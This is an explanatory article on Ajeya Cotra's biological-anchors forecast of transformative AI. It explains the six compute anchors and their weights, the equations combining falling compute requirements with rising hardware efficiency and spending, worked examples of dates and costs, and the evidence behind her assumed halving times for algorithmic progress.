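# Falling compute requirements and rising spending limits in biological-anchors forecasts of AI

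## What is a biological-anchors forecast?

A biological-anchors forecast estimates when very capable artificial intelligence will arrive, based on how much computation would be needed to train it. Nobody has built such a system, so forecasters can't measure that amount. Instead, they anchor a guess to a quantity from biology, such as the amount of computing a human brain does between birth and adulthood. To turn the guess into a date, they estimate how much computation a developer could buy in each future year.

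Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known forecast of this kind for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation wanted to know whether there was a good case for expecting such AI within ten to twenty years. Cotra told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview that a good case would justify putting more money into AI risk and spending it on more specific bets. Her long report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), has four parts and comes with a spreadsheet and code. She released it as a draft and warned in the announcement post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), that the numbers were "very much in flux" and did not represent the foundation's institutional view.

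"TAI" stands for transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the foundation as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra made this measurable by tying it to growth: transformative AI makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast, doubling in roughly two and a half years instead of the current twenty-five or so. The definition concerns only effects, so it leaves open whether the AI is one program or many, and whether it can do everything a person can. Cotra needed something more concrete for the calculation, so she used a "transformative model", a single trained model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it.

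Training is the process that gives such a model its abilities. A neural network starts out as a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with more or less random values. The developer feeds it examples, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the network does slightly better next time. A training run is this process carried out once from start to finish. Its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, while FLOP/s is a measure of speed, in operations per second. According to Cotra, the largest run of 2019 produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft. It took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million.

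### Two questions

Cotra split the forecast into two questions. The first is how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms and network designs of 2020. Her answer, called the 2020 requirement, is a probability distribution. The second is when some developer could afford the required computation. That depends on how fast better algorithms reduce the requirement, how fast hardware gets cheaper, and how much developers will spend on a single training run.

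The gap between the two was enormous when she wrote. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, Karnofsky estimated that training a model somewhat larger than a human brain on the hardest human tasks would cost around a million trillion dollars at the prices of the time, far more than all the wealth in the world.

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made simpler forecasts in the 1980s and 1990s. They estimated the brain's computing power and projected hardware prices forward until a machine of that power became cheap. Cotra objected to this approach, telling Filan that owning a computer able to run a brain does not give anyone the program to run on it. Training is the search for that program, and in her report she mostly tries to estimate its cost.

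### The six anchors

Estimates of how much computation went into "training" the human brain depend on whether one counts from birth or from the first neurons to evolve, and on what one thinks researchers can copy from nature without repeating the work. Cotra therefore used six anchors and weighted each by her probability that it describes the real requirement.

| Anchor | What sets the estimate | Median 2020 requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
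|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
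| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None is enough | Requirement larger than any anchor predicts | no estimate | 10% |

The weights for the short and long horizons are sometimes reversed. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives 15% for short and 20% for long in its visual guide to the report. Cotra's own text gives 20% for short and 15% for long, and her subtotals agree. For example, she gives the three anchors that require the least compute a combined weight of 35%, which is only correct if the short horizon has 20%. The guide's medians for the short and long horizons also differ from hers, each by about a factor of ten.

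The lifetime anchor starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs in a billion seconds, about 32 years, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra thought this estimate was much too low, because artificial networks learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on roughly a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. She raised the median estimate by a factor of 1,000, an adjustment she calls somewhat arbitrary.

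She then adjusted all the anchors, reasoning that if 10²³ FLOP had been enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model. She set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to zero and reduced the probabilities between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP by an amount that shrank as the requirement rose. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP. It removed about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's probability and barely changed the others.

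The evolution anchor is at the opposite end of the range. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any moment, each with a nervous system about as powerful as a nematode worm's, which performs 10,000 FLOP per second. Together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or about 10⁴¹ FLOP over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons evolved.

Cotra put a 10% chance on the requirement being larger than every anchor, in which case the model assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century. She could see someone defending a probability of 25%, but not 50%. Her main evidence was that the whole AlphaStar run used less computation than one second of evolution, and that a second of evolution at the time nervous systems first appeared should produce something like a tiny jellyfish.

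### How a neural-network anchor works

The three neural-network anchors together receive 65% of the weight and are the most complicated. They start from an estimate of how much computation the brain does per second. Cotra took her central estimate, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, from a separate study by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. It is based on the brain having 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing about once a second, with each firing equivalent to one to ten FLOP. Cotra then multiplied by ten because human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, as cameras are compared with eyes. That gives a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time it needs to take in as much as a person does in one second.

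From the speed she derived the number of parameters. Existing networks perform a fairly steady number of operations per parameter, and a ratio of about 30 per subjective second gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The number of parameters in turn sets the amount of data, since bigger networks need more examples. In the formula

training FLOP = F × H × (K × Pᵅ)

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, and P is its parameter count. K and α describe how the amount of data needed grows with model size. In one worked example, Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With those values, a model of this size needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, or roughly two per parameter.

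H is the effective horizon length, the amount of subjective time the model must run to get feedback from one training example. A language model gets feedback as soon as it guesses the next word, so its horizon is around a second. A StarCraft program that learns only from wins and losses must play a whole game before it gets feedback. With a horizon of 8.8 hours, the middle of the medium range, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra used probability distributions instead of these single values, and her median was lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

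She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. The formula multiplies by it, and she considered any value from one second to several years plausible, so it alone can change the answer by eight or nine orders of magnitude.

A long horizon might be needed because a model that transforms the economy would probably have to learn new skills about as quickly as a person does. The standard training algorithm is far less efficient and had not improved much in decades, so Cotra expected researchers to use meta-learning, which means training models to learn. Evolution seems to have given animals the ability to learn in a similar way, with feedback once per generation. In meta-learning, telling which of two similar models learns better might take months or years of subjective time per example.

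However, researchers have many ways to give feedback earlier. They can reward steps that they expect to pay off later, as adults praise a child for brushing its teeth. They can also break a long chain of reasoning into short steps that a model learns one at a time. Long-range skills may also be simple enough to learn from few examples. For example, OpenAI's Dota program beat strong humans at matches of about twenty minutes while training on a horizon of about two minutes.

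Cotra used a toy calculation to show how strongly the effective horizon depends on the way training examples are divided between short and long skills. Suppose a fraction of the examples goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody knew which fraction was closer to the truth, and Cotra reports that differing intuitions about it explained a good deal of the disagreement among the people she consulted.

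The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon but a far smaller P. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and a network that could work with that many parameters would need far fewer examples. Cotra doubted that anyone could design such a network soon. On the ordinary neural-network assumptions, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does would have cost around $200 million to train in 2020, so the absence of such a model proved little. On the genome assumption, it would have cost only two or three million dollars, and people had tried to build such models without much success. Cotra took that as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

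Cotra acknowledges that the final weights are a matter of judgment. She treats the long horizon as a naive default that leans cautious, and thinks it 80% likely that this much computation or less would be enough. She gives the medium horizon the most weight because she found it easy to believe that the shortcuts would cut the horizon by two or three orders of magnitude, but harder to believe that they would cut it by five or six. Most of the criticism she had received by the time of the interview was about the weights. She had checked them by weighting every anchor equally, and the median date hardly moved. The chance of transformative AI within five or ten years did change considerably, which matters because the foundation cared most about the early years. Some critics reject the use of biology altogether.

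### Affordable is not the same as built

Combining the requirement with the budget gives the probability, for each year, that somebody could afford to train a transformative model. Epoch AI reads a probability of about 47% before 2050 from the report's final curve. Strictly, this is the chance that somebody could afford the computation by then. Cotra uses it as a stand-in for the chance that transformative AI exists, and she acknowledges the ways the two can differ.

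AI could transform the economy before anyone can pay for one giant training run, because developers might combine many specialised models or write parts of the program by hand. For this reason, Epoch AI calls the single-model route unusually brute-force and treats the date it forecasts for that route as a soft upper bound on the actual date.

Transformative AI could also come later than forecast. A developer that can afford the computation may still lack suitable data, or a training environment in which a model can attempt a hard task millions of times. Karnofsky adds that the developer must also hire researchers and run experiments, and that setting up the trial and error might be prohibitively difficult. He reports that Cotra thinks the forecast is probably too aggressive about the next few years and too conservative more than fifty years out.

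Filan also pointed out that a run takes time even after someone has paid for it. A job of 10³⁰ FLOP on a machine that does 10²⁰ per second would last about 100,000 days, or nearly three centuries. Cotra replied that developers can process huge numbers of examples in parallel, so the real delay might be short. She was fairly comfortable with that answer for the anchors that require less compute. She was unsure it would work for evolution and the longest horizons, because a model cannot receive feedback on a subjective year until it has completed that year, and she accepted that the delay might extend the late end of the forecast.

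## How do a falling requirement and a rising budget give a date and a cost?

The forecast date is the first year in which the largest training run anyone would pay for has enough compute to train a transformative model. The forecast cost is the price of that run. The compute requirement, the price of hardware and developers' spending each change by a steady percentage a year until they reach a limit, so anyone who picks a value for the 2020 requirement can find the date with simple arithmetic.

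### The equations

Let R be the 2020 requirement in FLOP and h the halving time in years. Then

requirement in year y = R × 2^(−(y − 2020)/h)

With h at 2.5 years, the requirement falls to a quarter of R by 2025 and a sixteenth by 2030. It never falls below R ÷ 10^c, where c is the improvement ceiling in orders of magnitude. Cotra set h between 2 and 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, because she expected slower progress on a transformative model than researchers had measured in image recognition.

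The two equations for the budget start in 2025 instead of 2020. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, Cotra expected training runs to grow very fast between 2020 and 2025 and more slowly afterwards. She therefore guessed the 2025 values directly and ran the slower trends from there:

FLOP per dollar in year y = 4 × 10¹⁷ × 2^((y − 2025)/2.5)

willingness to spend in year y = $1 billion × 2^((y − 2025)/2)

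The hardware equation holds until a dollar buys 10²⁴ FLOP. The spending equation holds until willingness to spend reaches its cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. After that, the budget grows only as fast as GDP, at 3% a year. Cotra chose the 1% cap with wartime and space-race megaprojects in mind.

Multiplying dollars by FLOP per dollar gives the largest affordable run. In 2025 that is 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹⁷, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 4,000 times the AlphaStar run of 2019. Transformative AI arrives in the first year when

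willingness to spend × FLOP per dollar ≥ requirement

and its cost is the willingness to spend in that year. All amounts are in 2020 dollars and cover only the computation for the final run, so salaries and earlier experiments come on top.

The limits in these equations are more abrupt than those in Cotra's spreadsheet. She mostly used S-shaped curves, on which a quantity improves at a constant rate for a while and then levels off gradually. The equations give much the same answer when every quantity is far from its limit, but they are too optimistic close to a limit, because progress on an S-shaped curve has already begun to slow there.

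### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that R is 10³⁴ FLOP, the halving time is 2.5 years, and the largest economy had a GDP of $21 trillion in 2020, roughly that of the United States. This R falls between the medians of the genome and medium-horizon anchors, and the improvement ceiling is three orders of magnitude, as it is for both anchors.

By 2025, better algorithms have halved the requirement twice, to 2.5 × 10³³ FLOP. The budget buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too little by a factor of 6.25 million. This gap is about 22.6 doublings, a convenient unit because doublings can be added, whereas factors have to be multiplied.

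Spending contributes half a doubling a year, since it doubles every two years. Hardware contributes 0.4 and algorithms another 0.4, since each takes 2.5 years to double or halve. Together they close the gap by 1.3 doublings a year, a factor of about 2.5. The number of years left after 2025 is therefore

22.6 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5) = 17.4

and the lines cross in mid-2042.

If spending kept doubling every two years, it would be $411 billion on the date when the budget first buys enough compute to meet the requirement. The spending cap on that date is slightly lower, so the training run costs $407 billion. The cap starts to limit spending only about two weeks earlier, so it moves the date by a few days at most. A dollar then buys 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the budget buys 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. This equals the requirement, which better algorithms have cut to about 1/500 of its 2020 level.

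Spending closed the 6.25 million-fold gap by a factor of 407, and hardware and algorithms closed it by a factor of 124 each. Spending contributes the most because it has the shortest doubling time, and it is also the first of the three to reach its limit.

Karnofsky describes the same calculation as a comparison of two sums of money, the cost of the training run and the amount AI companies can spend. In the example, the run would cost $6,250 trillion in 2025. Better hardware and algorithms together halve that cost every 1.25 years, while the budget grows from $1 billion, until both reach $407 billion.

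The price of the run keeps falling after it meets the budget. Ten years later the same run would cost about $13 billion, even though algorithms stop improving in late 2044 and only hardware improves after that. The forecast cost is therefore what the first developer able to afford the run would pay. A developer who waited a few years would pay far less, but under the forecast's assumptions, the run starts as soon as anyone can afford it.

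### Effective compute

One can also hold the requirement at R and credit algorithmic gains to the budget. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. In the example, with 2020 as the base year, algorithms are four times as efficient by 2025, so that year's budget of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP amounts to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. The effective budget grows about 2.5-fold a year and reaches 10³⁴ FLOP in mid-2042. The date is the same under both methods because dividing the requirement by the efficiency gain has the same effect as multiplying the budget by it.

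Effective compute is useful because it combines all the progress in a single number, but that number depends on what the algorithms are for. Cotra gave each anchor its own halving time and ceiling, so one FLOP in 2050 does the work of 1,000 FLOP from 2020 under the medium-horizon anchor but only 100 under the lifetime anchor. Applying a single growth rate for effective compute to every kind of model assumes that algorithms improve equally fast for all of them.

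### What a factor of ten costs in years

The six anchors have medians spread over thirteen orders of magnitude, so it matters how far the date moves when the requirement changes by one. A factor of ten is 3.32 doublings. The delay it causes is 3.32 divided by the number of doublings a year at the time, and that number drops each time a trend reaches its limit. In the worked example it drops three times:

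| Period | What still improves | Doublings a year | Years per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until mid-2042 | Spending, hardware and algorithms | 1.30 | 2.6 |
| Mid-2042 to late 2044 | Hardware and algorithms; spending grows only with GDP | 0.84 | 3.9 |
| Late 2044 to 2078 | Hardware; spending grows only with GDP | 0.44 | 7.5 |
| After 2078 | Spending grows only with GDP | 0.04 | 78 |

Once the budget hits the cap, spending almost stops contributing, because GDP growth of 3% adds just 0.043 doublings a year. Before then, the budget gains on the requirement at a rate that would take about four years to reach a factor of ten. That period lasts only two and a half years here, so the budget gains less than one order of magnitude.

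These rates spread out the later dates in the forecast. In the next table, only R changes from the example, rising by a factor of 100 with each row.

| 2020 requirement (FLOP) | Arrival | Cost | Delay compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 2032 | $12 billion | |
| 10³² | 2037 | $70 billion | 5 years |
| 10³⁴ | 2042 | $407 billion | 5 years |
| 10³⁶ | 2055 | $590 billion | 13 years |
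| 10³⁸ | 2070 | $920 billion | 15 years |
| 10⁴⁰ | about 2150 | $10 trillion | 81 years |

Across the first three rows, the cost rises nearly sixfold with each five-year delay. Once spending reaches the cap, the cost grows slowly with GDP, and a higher compute requirement almost entirely means a later date. Someone who expects transformative AI before the early 2040s therefore has to be quite unsure what it will cost, even if they are fairly sure about the date. For someone who expects it later, the cost is 1% of GDP and the main uncertainty is the date.

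The starting values also affect the date. If hardware in 2025 were ten times as expensive as Cotra guessed, the date would move as much as if the requirement were ten times as large. In the example, arrival would move from 2042 to 2047. The tenfold increase adds 3.32 doublings. The budget makes up nearly two-thirds of these before algorithms reach their ceiling in late 2044, and the rest take almost three more years.

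A tenfold error in 2025 spending has a smaller effect. With $100 million instead of $1 billion, the budget reaches the cap seven years later, in 2049, and doubles every two years until then. The lines cross in late 2044, a delay of two and a half years, at a cost of around $100 billion. The lower starting budget reduces the forecast cost because hardware and algorithms have had longer to bring the price down, and the budget is still below the cap when the lines cross.

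The cap affects the cost much more than the date. Halving it to 0.5% of GDP lowers the example's cost to $211 billion and delays arrival by only about a year, to 2043. Doubling it to 2% changes almost nothing, because the budget has barely reached 1% of GDP when it first covers the requirement. For any later arrival date, the cost in this kind of forecast is close to the share of GDP that a developer is assumed to be willing to spend.

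### From one requirement to a probability

So far R has been a single number. Cotra had a probability distribution for each anchor, and her spreadsheet repeats the comparison for every year from 2025 to 2100. For each anchor it takes the distribution of the 2020 requirement and shifts the whole of it downwards by the improvement in algorithms since 2020. It then finds the share of the distribution that lies at or below the largest affordable run. That share is the chance that the run is affordable if the anchor is right. The overall probability is the weighted sum:

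probability by year y = sum over anchors of (weight × share affordable by year y)

By 2036, the short-horizon anchor's median requirement has fallen from 10³¹ FLOP to about 2.5 × 10²⁹, and the budget buys 3.8 × 10²⁹. Slightly more than half of the anchor's distribution falls below that amount. Because the anchor has 20% of the weight, it adds about 11 percentage points to the total probability.

The 10% of the weight that lies beyond all the anchors adds nothing to the sum. Cotra separately considered the chance that a breakthrough would make an impossibly difficult training problem feasible.

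Cotra's main forecast uses a single number for each year's budget, with no uncertainty about hardware prices or spending. The width of the published curve therefore comes only from uncertainty about the compute requirement. Including uncertainty about spending and hardware prices would flatten the curve, putting more probability in both the early and the late years.

Even a symmetrical distribution for R gives a lopsided distribution of dates. Suppose that R in the worked example follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 10³⁴, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. A bell curve has 16% of its probability more than one standard deviation below the centre and the same share more than one above. The table of requirements then gives a 16% chance of arrival by 2037, 50% by 2042 and 84% by 2055. Lowering R by one standard deviation from the centre makes the date five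 years earlier, while raising it by the same amount makes the date thirteen years later.

The same method roughly reconstructs the whole forecast. The next table applies the simple equations to Cotra's median, halving time and ceiling for each anchor, with the same 2020 GDP as before. The last column also assumes, for illustration, that each anchor's distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude.

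| Anchor | Halving time | Most that algorithms can cut the requirement | Year the median becomes affordable | Cost in that year | Chance it is affordable by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 2027 | $3 billion | Over 99% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 years | 100-fold | 2035 | $38 billion | 95% |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 2042 | $380 billion | 82% |
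| Neural network, medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 2043 | $420 billion | 66% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 2062 | $740 billion | 20% |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 2077 | $1.2 trillion | 2% |

The genome and medium-horizon anchors become affordable within two years of each other, although their median compute requirements differ by a factor of ten. Algorithms improve faster under the medium-horizon anchor, which offsets most of that difference before algorithmic progress reaches its ceiling in 2039.

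By the end of 2043, the budget has passed the median requirements of four anchors that together carry 65% of the weight, but the overall probability is only about 45%. When the budget reaches an anchor's median, it covers only half of that anchor's probability. The other half lies at larger requirements, which take much longer to reach. A forecast with most of its weight on anchors whose medians are reached by the mid-2040s can therefore still have its own median around 2050.

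Multiplying the last column by the weights and adding the results gives 55% by 2050. The same calculation gives 7% by 2030, 20% by 2036 and 84% by 2100. The published figures for 2030, 2036, 2050 and 2100 are 8%, 18%, 47% and 78%. The reconstruction is close for the early dates but too high for the later ones, probably mainly because progress on the S-shaped curves slows well before it stops. The real distributions are also not exact bell curves, partly because Cotra removed some of the probability at the low end.

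The reconstruction also shows why equal weights hardly moved Cotra's median date but raised her early probabilities. With 15% on each of the six anchors, the probability for 2050 stays at 55%, because the lifetime anchor's contribution rises by as much as the medium-horizon anchor's falls. The probability for 2030 rises from 7% to 12%, because equal weighting triples the weight of the lifetime anchor, and only the lifetime and short-horizon anchors have much probability on requirements that are affordable that early.

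### The published dates

People have quoted Cotra's report as giving a median of 2050, 2052 or 2053. The best figure for the output of the calculation is 2052, the year in which Epoch AI reads the final curve as reaching 50%. Some readers of the spreadsheet put the same crossing in 2053. The 2050 figure is Cotra's stated median for the arrival of transformative AI. She guessed that the reasons to expect it before the affordability date and the reasons to expect it after roughly cancelled out, and she chose a round number to avoid suggesting too much precision.

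Looser versions are also common. Karnofsky gives about 50% by 2055, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, describes the forecast as centred around the 2050s. All of these are consistent with the spreadsheet. The curve rises by less than two percentage points a year around its midpoint, so small differences in rounding the probability change the date by several years.

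The best-guess forecast gives a probability of 18% by 2036. Karnofsky more cautiously summarizes this as "more than 10%", a level the curve passes in 2031. The probability reaches 78%, or about 80%, by 2100 and does not reach 90% before the calculation ends.

The far end of the curve rises slowly because every trend has reached its limit by then. Under the simple equations, hardware stops improving in 2078, and the largest run anyone can afford in 2100 is about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. By that time, better algorithms have reduced the evolution anchor's median requirement to 10³⁶ FLOP, so the budget only just exceeds the median. Waiting longer would raise the curve very little.

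The spending cap is about $540 billion in 2052, the median date, so that is the implied cost of the training run. If transformative AI first became affordable in 2036, the run would cost about $45 billion. The forecast puts the probability of affordability by that year at 18%.

Cotra published an aggressive and a conservative forecast alongside the best guess, which has a median of 2052. The aggressive median is about 2040, 12 years earlier. The conservative median is 28 to 38 years later, since accounts of the report give either 2080 or 2090. Part of this asymmetry would appear even if the two forecasts differed from the best guess by equal factors in opposite directions, because progress slows over time. In some of the years between 2040 and 2052, spending, hardware and algorithms all improve together, and a factor of ten takes 2.6 years. Between 2052 and 2080, it takes at least 7.5 years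 once algorithms have reached their ceiling, and far longer by the end, when hardware stops improving as well.

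## Why did the report let the requirement halve only every two to three years?

Cotra started from evidence that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a fixed task every 13 to 36 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, mainly because researchers cannot work directly on reducing the compute such a model needs before one exists.

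Cotra says she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on the 2020 requirement, hardware prices or spending, in a note quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. She also considered her forecasts of algorithmic progress, hardware prices and spending "much more tentative and unstable" than her distributions for the anchors, according to a passage quoted in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. She urged readers to put their own numbers into the spreadsheet.

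### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Her main source was a study of image recognition. AlexNet is a neural network from 2012 that classified photographs better than any earlier system and set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, asked how much computation later networks needed to match it. The two OpenAI researchers used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and set the target at 79.1% "top-5" accuracy. A network reaches this target when its five best guesses include the correct label for 79.1% of the images. They trained newer networks from scratch, mostly with public code, and counted the computation each one used before it reached the target:

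training FLOP = FLOP per image × images in the dataset × passes through the dataset

AlexNet took 90 passes through the training data at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-B0, a network from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. With about 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per image, the total number of operations fell 44-fold in seven years, a trend that corresponds to a halving every 16 months.

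Hernandez and Brown measured 16 networks, but the trend line uses only six: AlexNet and the five that each set a new record for efficiency. Two of the newer networks needed more compute than AlexNet. The halving time depends only slightly on how much of AlexNet's training is counted. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and counting only those would reduce the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold, for a halving time of about 17 months. A comparison at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a later network, also gave 17 months.

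Progress on the other tasks in the study was faster. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer, a 2017 design, matched a model from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, so the compute needed halved every six months. The compute needed for a given level of play fell eightfold in about a year for the board game Go and fivefold in two months for the video game Dota. Each of these figures compares only two systems, and the game results came from single research groups, so Hernandez and Brown cautioned against treating them like the trend in image recognition. Still, Cotra started from image recognition, the slowest of the four tasks. Even for that task, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) later estimated that effective compute doubles every nine months, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 months.

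### Older evidence from other kinds of algorithm

Hernandez and Brown also looked at software for mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers. On a benchmark of 1,892 problems, with hardware held fixed, the time to find solutions halved every 13 months over 21 years. They warn that the head of a company selling such software designed the benchmark and had an incentive to show a lot of progress.

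Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, had collected evidence from a wider range of fields: logic problems, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (which includes mixed-integer programming) and machine learning. She concluded that algorithms had typically contributed 50% to 100% as much progress as hardware.

Cotra did not examine Grace's paper in detail. Most of it predates the boom in neural networks, and its results are hard to convert into the compute needed for a fixed task. She relied instead on Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy. He thought Grace's results were consistent with compute requirements halving every 13 to 36 months. Simple arithmetic gives a similar range. If hardware speed doubles every 18 months and algorithms contribute half as many doublings, each algorithmic doubling takes 36 months.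 For mixed-integer programming, each doubling takes 13 months.

The quality of Grace's data varied a lot between domains. For the logic problems, she had 190,074 timings on 3,015 problems from competitions in 2007, 2009 and 2011. Among the problems that organisers had taken from industry or written by hand, she could compare 189 across consecutive competitions. The best solving time for these fell by 19% a year, which is a halving every 3.3 years. Her summary of the field gives 5% to 15% a year, or at least five years per doubling of speed. Both rates are slower than the slow end of Christiano's range. For chess and Go, she had decades of ratings but only rough estimates of how much of the improvement came from hardware. Other people had picked her physics examples to show how much software had improved.

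Progress on the logic problems was also faster for the harder ones. Solving times fell by 9% a year for problems that had initially taken less than a second, but by 24% a year for those that had taken more than 100 seconds. If machine learning follows the same pattern, matching AlexNet's accuracy is a poor guide to progress on the hardest tasks, because that accuracy had become easy to reach by 2019. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the forecast's late date largely to this problem, citing later research in which the speed of progress differed about tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

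### Were there good reasons to assume slower progress?

Cotra thought both sets of measurements might overestimate progress on a transformative model because they cover narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could work on directly. Nobody can measure how much compute a transformative model needs, so any savings have to come from work on other systems, such as image classifiers or language models.

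Grace gives some support for this, warning that easily measured qualities may improve faster than the ones people care about and that her estimates are probably optimistic. Hernandez and Brown likewise expected similar rates mainly on tasks that had attracted heavy investment and seen obvious progress, and thought certain reasoning tasks might gain much less.

However, the AlexNet result was itself largely a by-product of other work. Researchers tuned the newer networks for final accuracy, and few people cared how little compute a network needed to match AlexNet. Three of the five record-setters belonged to families designed for mobile devices. The techniques that Hernandez and Brown credit with most of the reduction in compute, such as better ways of connecting and scaling layers, are also fairly general. This indirect progress still halved the compute requirement every 16 months.

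Grace's competition data also suggest that direct work on a benchmark matters less than one might fear. Some problems appeared in several competitions, so programmers could have tuned their software to solve them. But the software improved more on randomly generated problems, which the organisers replaced for each competition.

Cotra's other reason was that a transformative model might need progress on several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control. This slows the total only if some of them lag behind. Suppose training consists of three parts that each take a third of the compute. If the compute needed for each part halves every 16 months, so does the total. If one part halves only every 36 months while the other two keep the faster rate, the total falls about 27-fold in ten years, an average halving time of 2.1 years. The slow part then accounts for 90% of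 the remaining compute. One lagging skill would be enough to justify Cotra's two-year figure, although researchers would have a strong incentive to concentrate on the slowest part.

There was also an argument for assuming faster progress. Hernandez and Brown measured compute savings only after AlexNet had first reached its accuracy. They did not count the earlier progress that made that accuracy possible, and they thought progress of this kind was probably larger. For example, they guessed that simply scaling up DQN, an early game-playing program, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo did. Nobody had trained a transformative model by 2020, so all the progress in Cotra's forecast comes before the first success, when Hernandez and Brown expected efficiency to improve fastest.

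On balance, the evidence gave little reason to prefer two or three years to 16 months. Cotra acknowledged that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would reasonably adjust the numbers in the other direction. The choice matters because the differences compound. Between 2020 and 2036, the requirement falls about 4,100-fold with a halving time of 16 months, 256-fold with two years and 40-fold with three, unless it reaches a limit first.

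### The halving times and their ceilings

The next table adds two columns to the earlier figures for each anchor. The first gives the year in which algorithms reach the improvement ceiling. The second gives the year in which the median would become affordable if the requirement halved every 16 months, as it did for AlexNet, and everything else stayed the same.

| Anchor | Halving time | Ceiling, in orders of magnitude | Year algorithms reach the ceiling | Year the median becomes affordable | The same, halving every 16 months |
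|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 | 2043 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 years | 2 | 2039 | 2035 | 2033 |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 | 2049 | 2042 | 2039 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2 years | 3 | 2039 | 2043 | 2043 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2 years | 4 | 2046 | 2062 | 2062 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 5 | 2053 | 2077 | 2077 |

The report generally assumes that the anchors with the largest compute requirements will see faster reductions in those requirements, and it sets a higher limit on the total reduction. This is reasonable if training methods that use a great deal of compute leave researchers more inefficiency to remove.

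Faster algorithmic progress does not move the median date for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, which together carry 55% of the weight. Under these anchors, algorithms reach the limit of their improvement before the budget covers the required compute, so a shorter halving time would only make them reach that limit sooner.

The ceilings look low compared with the measurements Cotra used. The compute needed to train a model to AlexNet's level fell 44-fold in seven years, yet the lifetime and short-horizon ceilings allow only a 100-fold reduction in the eighty years to 2100. In mixed-integer programming, the compute requirement halved every 13 months for 21 years, a reduction of more than 600,000-fold, which exceeds even the evolution anchor's ceiling.

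The human brain gives another reason to think the requirement could fall further. Even after the largest reduction the forecast allows, the medium-horizon median is 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, 30 million times Cotra's estimate of the computation a brain performs in its first 32 years. The comparison is not entirely fair, because evolution had already shaped the brain before it began to learn, and researchers would have to find an equally good starting point themselves. But it does show that a system can learn human skills with far less computation than that median.

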